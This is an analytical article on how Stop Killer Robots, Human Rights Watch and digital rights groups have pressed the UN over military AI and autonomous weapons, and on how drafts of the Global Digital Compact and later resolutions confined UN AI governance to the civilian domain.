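# Stop Killer Robots and allied groups on including military AI in UN governance

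## The campaign, its allies and the UN's separate forums for civilian and military AI

The United Nations discusses civilian and military artificial intelligence (AI) in separate forums. Its general work on AI, set out in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, covers only non-military uses. States discuss military AI and autonomous weapons, often called "killer robots", in disarmament meetings, which have different rules. Two groups of non-governmental organisations have pressed states to do more. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, campaigns for a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision about each one. Digital rights organisations, which mostly work on surveillance, privacy and free expression, have been more critical of the separation between civilian and military forums.

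### The weapons campaign

Human Rights Watch and six other groups formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly the following year. All seven worked in humanitarian disarmament, the field behind the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. That background explains much of the campaign's method. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Human Rights Watch argued that a treaty can influence even states that refuse to join it, because it stigmatizes the weapon, and that committed states can negotiate a strong treaty in 15 months or less once they leave a deadlocked forum.

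The coalition had more than 270 member organisations in 70 countries at the time of that submission. By the end of 2025 it had 301 in 76 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign until 2021. Mines Action Canada, another member, later managed the campaign's money and staff. In 2025 the campaign became an independent association with its own secretariat in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* lists twelve organisations on the coalition's steering committee, including Amnesty International, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the British weapons policy group Article 36.

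Human Rights Watch remains on that committee and supplies much of the campaign's legal argument. Since 2012 it has published more than two dozen reports on autonomous weapons, most of them with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. The first, *Losing Humanity* (2012), dealt with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, and relied mainly on two of its rules. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Human Rights Watch and the clinic argued that a machine would struggle with both because it could not interpret subtle cues in people's behaviour or make case-by-case judgments. Later reports addressed accountability, arguing that a court would find it hard, and perhaps unfair, to convict an operator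 who could neither predict nor control what the weapon did.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), again written with the clinic, extends the case to human rights law, which applies in peacetime as well as in war and so also covers the police. The report examines the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, and the principles of dignity and non-discrimination. Human Rights Watch accepts that human soldiers and police officers violate these rights too, but argues that people can also uphold the rights of others and can understand and face the consequences when they do not.

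Better technology could weaken some of these arguments more than others. The claim that a machine will misread a frightened person is partly a forecast about engineering, so it could weaken as systems improve. Human Rights Watch thinks machines are unlikely ever to read people as well as a person does. It adds that the dignity objection would stand even if they did, because a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. A reader who rejects that moral premise is left with the arguments about misreading people and about accountability.

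### One target list, two systems

To illustrate the main terms, suppose an army's software searches phone records, location data and camera footage, and lists a hundred people it rates as probable fighters.

In one arrangement, an officer reviews the list. Each entry shows a name, a score and a location. The officer spends a few seconds on it and approves the strike, which a pilot then carries out. The software here is a decision support system. It analyses data and suggests targets or actions to a human, who is meant to decide.

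In the other arrangement, the same list goes straight to a drone. Someone launches the drone over a district, where it compares its sensor data with the profiles on the list and fires when it finds a match, without anyone reviewing the match first. The drone is an autonomous weapons system, meaning that it selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data, without a human choosing the specific target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of such weapons probably will not know who or what they will strike.

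The list-making software may be identical in the two cases, but the human's place in the sequence differs. For the same reason, the definition also covers some old and fairly simple equipment. Human Rights Watch counts missile defence systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx among existing weapons with a degree of autonomy, though their makers and users have limited them to narrow types of target and small areas. Newer systems are harder to document. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, while activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described select instances but no widespread rollout.

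The boundary is also less clear than the example suggests. If intelligence staff had studied and chosen each of the hundred people, a drone that only found and hit them would be more like a guided missile. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, describes a dispute between states over a similar boundary. India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly to exclude guided missiles. Most other states regard identification as part of selection and fear that adding the word "identify" would narrow the definition too far.

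Meaningful human control is the campaign's standard for judging both arrangements. It requires that a person understands, decides on and can answer for each use of force. Human Rights Watch breaks it into components that a treaty could regulate:

- the operator's understanding of how the system works;
- the system's predictability and reliability, and the operator's ability to intervene;
- limits on where and for how long the system operates, and on what it may attack.

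The drone in the example does badly on most of these. Whoever launched it chose a district and a list but cannot say whom it will kill or when. The officer approved every strike, but a few seconds is too short to learn why the software listed someone, let alone check whether it was right, so the officer's control may be little more than a formality. Human approval therefore keeps a system from being classed as an autonomous weapon without guaranteeing meaningful control, and a treaty confined to autonomous weapons might not cover the officer's list.

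The campaign's other central term, digital dehumanisation, applies to the people on the list. Stop Killer Robots' *Digital Dehumanisation* describes a process that reduces humans to data and then uses the data for decisions or actions that harm them. This happens in both arrangements, and it begins before anyone fires. The term also covers automated decisions outside war, such as in policing or at borders, and the campaign places autonomous weapons among the most severe cases. Critics of the term could fairly object that armies have always worked from descriptions, and that a uniform is also a crude kind of data. The campaign is concerned about proxies such as heat, weight or a pattern of movement, which a machine can match without anyone considering the individual.

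### Digital rights organisations

Privacy International and ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression group unconnected to Article 36, have taken part in the UN's debate on military AI. The wider field includes Access Now, which defends the digital rights of people at risk; the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on laws affecting civil society; and Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights in digital policy. A disarmament campaign typically starts from the use of force and asks whether a human controls it. These groups would start earlier in the example, with the phone records, and ask who collected them, under what law, and which company stored and processed them.

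Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) sets out this view in detail. Developers need large amounts of personal data to train, test and run autonomous weapons, and much of it comes from mass surveillance or from civilian sources such as social media. Yet data protection laws often exempt national security and defence, and the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI contain similar exclusions. Privacy International concludes that armies process this data in a regulatory vacuum. It also disputes the assumption that more data makes targeting more accurate. Its evidence is press reporting on Lavender, a target-recommendation system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza, where additional data seems to have multiplied the number of potential targets. This is evidence against assuming that more data always improves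 accuracy, though one reported case can't establish a general rule.

In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), staff of ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, discuss the UN's first meeting on military AI, held in June 2026. They found that delegates spoke mostly about humanitarian law, treated data as a neutral technical input and paid little attention to companies. They argue that human rights law continues to apply in armed conflict, and that research, procurement and data collection fall within its ordinary scope whether or not a war is going on. They also reject treating military AI as a distinct domain, since much of it builds on general-purpose models from companies that sell to both civilian and military customers.

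This leads to wider demands. During the June talks, Privacy International (2026) asked states for a moratorium on AI in the use of force, including decision support systems, until international rules and safeguards are in place. In the hypothetical case, the moratorium would stop both the officer's list and the drone. Privacy International also asked for privacy laws that specify which personal data a military may process and on what legal basis.

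However, the two camps increasingly overlap. Privacy International complains that the weapons debate focuses too narrowly on armed conflict, but that describes the diplomatic talks better than the campaign, whose stated goals also cover policing and border control. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots widened its mandate to include decision support and AI-enabled targeting. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, wrote of a "pipeline of harm" that begins with the collection of personal data, and of the need to break down silos between civilian and security AI. Privacy International has since joined the campaign's steering committee. But van Rooijen said that the campaign's primary objective is still a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and that it does not aim to be the expert at every stage of the pipeline. The campaign therefore does not necessarily share all of Privacy International's demands.

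### Where the UN discusses AI

Bruun and colleagues write that "there is a clear separation" within the UN between the governance of military and civilian AI. The governance of military AI is also divided, because states began to discuss autonomous weapons years before they took up other military uses of AI.

| Subject | Main forum | Who may attend | How it decides | Can it produce binding rules? |
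|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI governance (non-military) | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, alongside a 40-member scientific panel | Governments and other stakeholders; the General Assembly appoints the panel's members | It holds discussions; the panel reports on evidence | No |
| AI in the military domain | Informal exchanges, Geneva, June 2026 | All UN member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the Red Cross, academia, civil society and industry | It takes no decisions; the General Assembly votes on next steps | No |
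| Autonomous weapons | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and its expert group | The 128 states parties, observer states and, in formal sessions, civil society | By consensus | Yes, through a new protocol; none yet covers these weapons |

The CCW is the only one of these forums that can itself write binding rules. In 1995 its members adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In November 2026 the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding.

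Access can also be less secure than the table implies. According to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*, when CCW meetings ran out of formal time, they continued informally, and Russia then asked for civil society to leave. At one annual meeting, the campaigners had to go. A forum that admits observers to its formal sessions can still exclude them when states settle the final wording.

The General Assembly, which includes every UN member and decides by vote, offers another route to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news* records that 163 states supported a resolution on these weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee on 29 October 2026. Such a resolution does not bind states, but the Assembly can use one to open treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch has long favoured this course or a stand-alone process outside the UN. However, the military powers whose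 conduct matters most could decline to join any resulting treaty.

Decision support systems fall under the middle row of the table. The CCW group's mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons, and the Global Dialogue excludes military uses, so the officer's list falls to the June exchanges, which could not adopt a rule about it. The Global Dialogue covers a general-purpose language model when a hospital uses it, but disarmament diplomats deal with it when an army does, although the same company may have sold it to both.

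## The Global Digital Compact and the Advisory Body, 2023 to 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* reported that the United States led the work on it, more than 120 other states co-sponsored it, and it passed by consensus. Resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), recommends uses of AI for sustainable development, with safeguards. It is not binding, and it covers only civilian AI, because its preamble defines "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", for the purpose of the resolution, as systems "in the non-military domain".

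### Three objections to the limit

Nine digital rights groups, including Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, responded with a joint statement, Derechos Digitales' *Finding the good in the first UN General Assembly resolution*. They welcomed much of the resolution and praised its call on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Their five concerns included the separation of military from civilian AI, funding, and civil society's part in decisions. They objected to the separation for three reasons, which they gave in a few lines and did not develop. A government defending the resolution's limit to civilian AI could answer each by saying that leaving out military AI changes no law, so the rules that already bind armies stay in force.

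This reply works best against the groups' legal argument that blanket exemptions for the military and national security conflict with international law. Resolution 78/265 made only recommendations, so excluding the military from it released no one from a duty. The resolution's opening line reaffirms international law and the UN Charter, so an army that broke the laws of war could not defend itself by citing it. The groups pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which they said contains dangerous loopholes for police, migration and national security authorities. But the Act is binding, so an exclusion from it removes obligations that an authority would otherwise have.

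The resolution's exclusion of military AI is also narrower than the groups assumed. It applies to the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", but paragraph 5, which contains the call they praised, refers only to "artificial intelligence systems". Read literally, the call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law extends to armies. Critics of military AI can cite that paragraph, though a state could answer that the whole resolution concerns development and that the Assembly handled it under an economic and social agenda item.

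In December 2024, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), or resolution 79/239, explicitly affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The Assembly's work on the subject began in the session that opened in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Before that, states discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN. The United States had also issued its own political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, drawing on Defense Department guidelines, according to Arms Control Today's *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons*. The United States, which led resolution 78/265, therefore already had a separate, voluntary track for military uses.

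The appeal to existing law is a weaker answer to the groups' claim that words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" should apply to military AI at least as much as to civilian AI, because here the groups were asking for standards beyond the legal minimum. Resolution 78/265 recommends testing before deployment, ways for users and outsiders to report faults, protection of personal data, and human oversight of automated decisions. The humanitarian rules of distinction and proportionality are less detailed about how to test software or report its errors.

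Some of these measures would suit the battlefield better than others. An army could test the target-listing software from the earlier example and record each case where it named the wrong person. But the army would be very unlikely to notify everyone on the list and explain why they were on it, as the resolution recommends for people affected by automated decisions. The objection is therefore sound as a demand for comparable safeguards, but not for identical ones. States later accepted part of it, at least in words, by including "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in resolution 79/239's description of responsible military use.

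The groups' remaining complaint was that nothing marks the line between military and civilian AI, especially for dual-use systems, which serve both purposes. Resolution 78/265 is limited to the "non-military domain" but doesn't define it. The UN General Assembly's Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Both resolutions apply to AI systems from before the design stage to decommissioning. A company starting work on a general language model may not know whether armies will buy it, so its early decisions could fall under either resolution or both.

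Border control is also hard to classify as military or civilian. UNODA lists border security and counter-terrorism among the uses of AI in the military domain, while the nine groups discussed migration control and policing as areas where civilian rules should apply. The classification might depend on which agency operates the cameras. Existing law can bind the operator in either case, but it does not settle which recommendations the developer should follow. This uncertainty matters little for two non-binding resolutions. It mattered more when states used the same undefined phrase to limit the Global Digital Compact, which created new institutions.

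### Submissions to the Compact

Before governments began to negotiate the Compact, the UN invited governments, companies and civil society to say what it should contain. The UN's *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* lists well over a hundred papers, most of them from early 2023. The contributors include Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19 and the ICRC, but not Stop Killer Robots or Human Rights Watch. Contributors could also answer an online survey, so either group may have taken part without being listed, but there is no sign that either tried to shape the Compact.

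Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch were addressing other parts of the UN. In 2023 Stop Killer Robots sent its *Submission to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs* to inform the New Agenda for Peace, the Secretary-General's policy paper on international security. The campaign asked the Secretary-General to call for urgent negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons and counted 90 states in favour of one. In May 2024, while diplomats were revising the Compact, Human Rights Watch sent him its arguments for a separate report on autonomous weapons.

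The ICRC did address the Compact directly. In the ICRC's *Global Digital Compact* (2023), a submission dated 30 April 2023, it argued that discussions of digital governance must include armed conflict. It gave examples that do not fit neatly on either side of a military line:

- an army repurposes a civilian phone app to gather intelligence;
- private companies supply digital services to a warring party, which brings civilians closer to military operations;
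- a cyber operation cuts off electricity, water or medical care;
- a party to a conflict uses personal data to identify and target a specific group.

The ICRC's position also complicates the reply that existing law is enough. The ICRC, the guardian of humanitarian law, insisted that this law already applies to every digital operation in an armed conflict. It still asked for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, so it evidently does not consider existing law sufficient. It wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or that target people. For all others, it recommended effective human supervision and limits on the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the presence of civilians.

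The ICRC's recommendations extended to decision support systems. It wrote that people who use software to help make decisions in armed conflict need good information, enough time to deliberate and a way to account for the system's weaknesses. An officer who approves a target after a few seconds would not meet the time requirement. The ICRC was asking the drafters of a general digital agreement to consider a problem that no UN forum on weapons covered at the time.

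The ICRC urged states to prevent "the osmosis between civilian and military digital tools" and suggested that they keep military data and networks separate from civilian ones, so that attacks on military systems do not damage civilian ones. This recommendation concerns technical infrastructure and is compatible with discussing civilian and military AI in the same forum.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, came closest to opposing a civilian-only forum in advance. Its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) proposed a UN advisory body that could discuss any question of AI governance without the "thematic restrictions" of existing forums. The institute's main example of a restricted forum was the CCW. It noted that 67 UN member states did not belong to the convention, and that the talks there left out matters such as arms races, automated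 escalation, and autonomy in nuclear weapons. The institute also supported a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, so it evidently saw no conflict between a broad forum and a specialised treaty.

### How the limit spread from four passages to the whole Compact

Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations, and the successive drafts show how the treatment of military matters changed.

| Text | "Non-military" wording | Is humanitarian law among the stated foundations? | Does it link information manipulation to risks for peace and security? |
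|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, April 2024 | One passage, on AI safety standards | No | Yes |
| Revision 2, 26 June 2024 | Four passages, on cybersecurity and existing AI efforts | Yes | Yes |
| Revision 3, 11 July 2024 | One passage, which covers the whole Compact | No | No |
| Final text, September 2024 | One passage, which covers the whole Compact | No | No |

The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* already limited one provision to non-military AI. It proposed an annual dialogue on AI governance whose tasks included promoting standards on "non-military AI safety". The draft had no general restriction of this kind. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) lists no such restriction among the main changes in Revision 1, issued on 15 May.

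Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) contained the phrase "non-military domain" four times. Three instances concerned cybersecurity skills, standards and training, and the fourth described existing international efforts on safe and trustworthy AI. The paragraph that set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI had no such restriction, so a delegate could have argued that both might consider military AI. Unlike the zero draft, Revision 2 also named international humanitarian law among the foundations of digital cooperation.

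Two weeks later, the drafters removed all four instances and put the phrase into paragraph 4, which introduces the Compact as a whole. In the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), that paragraph limits everything the Compact sets out, including its objectives and commitments, to "the non-military domain". The drafters also deleted a mention of humanitarian law from paragraph 5 and, later in the text, a reference to the risks that information manipulation poses to international peace and security. The drafts do not identify the states that wanted these changes.

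One could defend the revision as tidying up. It merged four scattered qualifications into one, and an agreement that excludes military matters has less need to cite the law of war. Paragraph 5 still bases the Compact on international law, "including" certain branches of it, and an incomplete list of examples does not repeal the branches it omits. As with resolution 78/265, the change did not alter the legal obligations of any army.

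The general limit now covered the panel and the dialogue, and the Assembly repeated it when it set them up in 2025. The limit also applied to commitments on surveillance, human rights and internet shutdowns. The drafters also deleted a reference to humanitarian law, which protects much that is civilian, including hospitals, water systems and aid organisations. That reference would have been useful to people who depend on digital services during a war, whether or not the Compact dealt with weapons.

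Participants in an internet governance mailing list saw the problem. Kiki Fong Lim wrote on 29 August 2024 that the phrase had been helpful in the narrower places where it appeared earlier, but asked whether states could now set aside the Compact's commitments in a military domain. She wondered whether that domain included national security in general, or military action against civilians during unrest. Karakhanyan (2024), an administrator at the internet registry AMNIC, repeated the questions after seeing the draft of 6 September. The Compact asks states to refrain from internet shutdowns, but if soldiers shut down a region's internet during protests, a government could claim that the shutdown was military, and the text has no definition that could be used to dispute the claim.

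By then it was late to reopen the matter, because Revision 3 had gone out under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a state objects by a deadline. States did object in July, but the limit stayed in the later drafts. The final text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* keeps it in the same sentence and does not include humanitarian law among the compact's foundations.

### The response from digital rights groups

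Civil society had little time to react to Revision 3, which the UN had not published when states broke the silence procedure. A coalition of 35 organisations and two individuals still discussed the draft in detail in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 19 July. They asked member states to add references to international humanitarian law and refugee law "where relevant", but did not mention the new limit in paragraph 4.

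The coalition paid close attention to wording, and objected at some length to describing the internet as "reliable" because states might misuse an unfamiliar term. Seven of the nine groups that had criticised the military limit in resolution 78/265 signed the brief. The brief recommended that resolution's sixth preambular paragraph as a model because it lists every stage in the life cycle of an AI system, although the same paragraph contains the military limit. The brief was mainly about human rights, gender and internet governance, and its request for humanitarian law took up one sentence.

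After the adoption, the same seven groups joined others in a statement, ARTICLE 19's *Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*. They welcomed the Compact but regretted that it failed to integrate humanitarian law adequately, citing people's need for internet connections during conflicts and the need to protect digital infrastructure. They also noted that states had not carried over the commitment to stop using technologies that are incompatible with human rights. They again did not mention the civilian-only limit. The digital rights movement did criticise that limit in 2024, but its clearest objection concerned the earlier resolution. Its public statements on the Compact addressed the inadequate integration of humanitarian law but not the sentence in paragraph 4.

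### The Pact for the Future

World leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation. The main text of the Pact has a passage on autonomous weapons, but states confined the Compact to civilian matters.

Stop Killer Robots concentrated on the weapons passage. In *Pact for the Future directs states to advance discussions on killer robots* (2024), it welcomed the reference to autonomous weapons and the instruction to "advance with urgency discussions" on them, which it saw as evidence that states regarded the weapons as a global problem. It was disappointed that the passage had become much weaker over five revisions, and blamed pushback from "a tiny minority of states, including Russia, India, the UK, and the US". It complained that the adopted version neither identified the risks of autonomous weapons nor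 reflected the majority's view that a treaty was urgently needed.

The campaign asked the CCW's expert group to produce a binding instrument and to complete its work before the end of 2025 if possible. It also called for negotiations in a forum open to all states and civil society, where no one could block progress. The 2025 date passed without an agreement. Digital rights groups objected to the Compact's limit to the non-military domain, but the campaign did not comment on it.

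It quoted the Secretary-General, António Guterres, who told the summit that states were developing new technologies, including AI, in "a moral and legal vacuum". The phrase suits a campaign for new law, but it overstates the gap in existing law. The ICRC's more exact position is that humanitarian law already restricts autonomous weapons but leaves too much unsettled, so states should add specific rules.

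### The Advisory Body

While governments negotiated the Compact, the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI prepared its own recommendations on international governance. It published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The United Nations had chosen the body's 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominees. They served for a year in a personal capacity, so they could raise subjects that their governments preferred to leave to other forums.

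In the final report, the members warn that autonomous weapons, like the use of AI for public security, raise "serious legal, security and humanitarian questions". They consider military and police uses together, as the digital rights groups would have done. They also describe a global deficit in AI governance, in which accountability is frequently missing and compliance often depends on goodwill. This description would apply to the American declaration on military AI as well as to technology companies' voluntary promises. The warning does not include a proposed rule on autonomous weapons.

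In their joint statement on resolution 78/265, the nine digital rights groups had complained that the Advisory Body's interim report did not explain how countries would close the digital divide, the gap in access to technology between rich and poor. Neither Stop Killer Robots nor Human Rights Watch appears to have published a submission to the Advisory Body.

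## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 2025 to 2026

In the Global Digital Compact, UN member states promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI but left their design to later negotiations, which Costa Rica and Spain led in New York from early 2025. On 26 August, the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year the Panel summarises existing research in a report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days where governments and other stakeholders discuss that report. Both bodies must keep to civilian AI, and negotiators made the wording of this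 limit stricter as the talks went on.

### How the limit changed between drafts

The United Nations' first outline, the *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), proposed a panel to give early warnings about fast-moving AI technologies and did not distinguish civilian from military ones.

| Text | Date in 2025 | What the text describes as non-military |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper | 28 February | Nothing |
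| Revision 2 | 4 June | The Compact's objectives, principles, commitments and actions |
| Revision 3 | 24 June | The resolution itself |
| Revision 4 | 17 July | The resolution and the activities of both bodies |
| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August | The resolution and the activities of both bodies |

Revision 2 of the UN General Assembly's draft resolution only repeated the Compact's description of itself. A Panel member could have argued that the Compact's limit applied to the Compact's own commitments, while the Panel took its mandate from the new resolution. Revision 3 made that argument harder by stating that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes", but this wording did not necessarily forbid the bodies it created from discussing military AI. Revision 4 ruled out such discussion by naming "the activities of the Panel and the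 Dialogue", and the adopted resolution kept the phrase.

The limit appears in the preamble, after the words "bearing in mind", but not in the numbered paragraphs that set out the two mandates. Although preambles usually guide how people read a resolution and do not give instructions, this one refers directly to what the two bodies do. A Panel that published a chapter on targeting software would therefore struggle to show that it had stayed within its mandate.

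The drafts do not record which states asked for the stricter wording. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* presented the change in revision 3 as a clarification and did not name any state that had asked for it. There is also no voting record, because the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote.

One plausible reason for excluding military AI from the Dialogue is that the General Assembly had already begun separate work on it, under a resolution that excludes the civilian domain. In theory, the two resolutions together would cover every use of AI without overlap, but only if each use is clearly either military or civilian.

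### The dual-use objection

While states were still negotiating, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes*, published on 17 June 2025, warned that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems with clear human rights implications. The organisation was responding to revision 2, which it read as imposing the limit on the two new bodies. The wording did not quite do that, but revision 4 did within a month.

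The objection took up one sentence of the article, which did not ask states to remove the limit. The article ended with three recommendations to member states, on the selection of the Panel, the role of stakeholders in the Dialogue and links with UN human rights bodies.

Global Partners Digital had also signed a joint letter about the first full draft in April, with six other organisations and three academics. In the letter, ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), they asked states to base both mandates on international humanitarian law as well as human rights and refugee law. They also complained that the draft did not address high-risk uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition, but did not mention military AI or dual-use systems. They may have had nothing to object to yet, since Global Partners Digital wrote in June that the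 opening paragraph "now" limited the scope of the two bodies.

The letter's signatories also warned that the Dialogue's broad mandate might overlap with existing forums, and that negotiated outcomes would duplicate work in the General Assembly and the Security Council. They largely wanted to protect the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's established meeting on internet policy. But a state that wanted to leave military AI to disarmament diplomats could have used the same point about duplication to defend the limit.

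### One facial recognition system, two buyers

Suppose a company sells the same facial recognition system to a city's police and to an army. The police use it to compare 100,000 passers-by a day with a watchlist. If the system wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand, it produces about 100 false alerts a day. If five people on the watchlist also walk past and the system correctly matches all five, only five of the roughly 105 alerts are correct.

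The Panel could examine almost all of this. It could bring together published research on error rates, on whether the software misidentifies some groups more often than others, and on whether police officers check its matches or simply trust them. Governments could then discuss the findings at the Dialogue, because resolution 79/325 lists human rights and human oversight among the Dialogue's subjects.

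The army uses its copy to find people for a target list like the one in the earlier example. The Panel could not assess that use. The army's critics could still cite its findings on the police system because the software is the same, but the conditions are different. The army's pictures may come from a drone, at a poor angle, and a person whom the system misidentifies has no chance to show an identity card. The 100 false alerts that lead to unnecessary police stops in the city could lead to deaths in a war. Even without the limit, the Panel could only summarise existing research, and armies seldom publish how well their systems perform. But it could report that the evidence was missing.

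Global Partners Digital's objection was therefore too broad in one respect. Under the limit, a product does not fall entirely outside the Panel's remit just because an army has bought it. The Panel can also study how civilian AI affects security, for example through disinformation. The peace research institute SIPRI counts the Panel's creation among efforts to understand what civilian AI means for peace and security.

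The objection is stronger where military and civilian uses mix. The resolution uses the terms "non-military domain" and "for military purposes" but defines neither. If soldiers use the police cameras to identify protesters during a state of emergency, the user is military but the purpose is law enforcement. If the police send their matches to the army, the same match may serve both law enforcement and military purposes. A cautious Panel would probably avoid such cases, and a government that wanted to keep them out of a report could cite the resolution.

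### What speakers in Geneva said about military AI

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that the United States stayed away or took only a marginal part. If any state accepted the civilian-only limit to keep the largest military power involved, it did not achieve that.

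The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, merged the seven subjects in the resolution into four themes:

- the opportunities and wider implications of AI;
- gaps between countries in capacity and access;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- human rights, including transparency, accountability and human oversight.

Officials said at a briefing before the meeting that military uses fell outside the Dialogue's mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. In his opening speech, reported in the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Secretary-General Guterres said the Dialogue was about civilian AI, "but AI does not respect that line", because the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. He called for international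 law to ban "killer robots". He did not ask the Dialogue to take up the subject, and noted that states were already discussing it elsewhere.

Military AI came up again on the second day, in the session on human rights. According to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that automated decisions in military systems "can mean life or death". He argued that human oversight requires an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to change what a system does or stop it. Türk's standard is close to the campaign's idea of meaningful human control, although he was describing AI systems in general.

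Poland's representative warned that weapons were coming closer to choosing who lives and who dies. Peggy Hicks of Türk's office, who ran the session, said at the end that stronger human oversight was important for autonomous weapons as well as for AI agents. Access Now, which in 2024 had criticised the separation of military from civilian AI, made the most direct demand. Its *Oral Statement* (2026) called for a halt to the development and use of AI tools that facilitate violations of humanitarian and human rights law, especially in war. This demand would apply to a commercial cloud service as much as to a drone if either facilitated a violation.

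Nobody in the session objected that these remarks were outside the mandate, and the session's theme made them hard to exclude. Resolution 79/325 lists human rights in relation to AI among the Dialogue's subjects, along with human oversight "in a manner that complies with international law". Both subjects concern what happens to people, regardless of who operates the system. Human rights law continues to apply in armed conflict, so a speaker could discuss weapons as an extreme case of a subject on the agenda. This would have been harder in the session on capacity gaps.

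Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International did not speak in the human rights session. That is weak evidence of how much they cared about the Dialogue, because speakers had to register in advance and the chairs did not have time for everyone who registered.

### The coalitions' request and the official summary

On 31 July, five civil society coalitions set out what they wanted the co-chairs to include in their summary. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked for clear prohibitions or moratoria on uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, AI systems that "enable lethal force" and systems that make targeting decisions without meaningful human control (the wording of this last example is slightly garbled).

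The item on lethal force is broader than the treaty that Stop Killer Robots seeks. Software that suggests targets to an officer enables lethal force even if the officer makes every decision. A missile defence system that shoots down a crewed aircraft arguably does too. The coalitions described their examples as having "clear or emerging consensus". Many states support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but there is no comparable agreement to ban or suspend all AI that contributes to killing.

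The coalitions also relied on resolution 78/265, arguing that it explicitly supports prohibitions or moratoria. The resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it does not name any. Its preamble also defines its subject as AI in the non-military domain, so the resolution is a weak basis for banning military uses.

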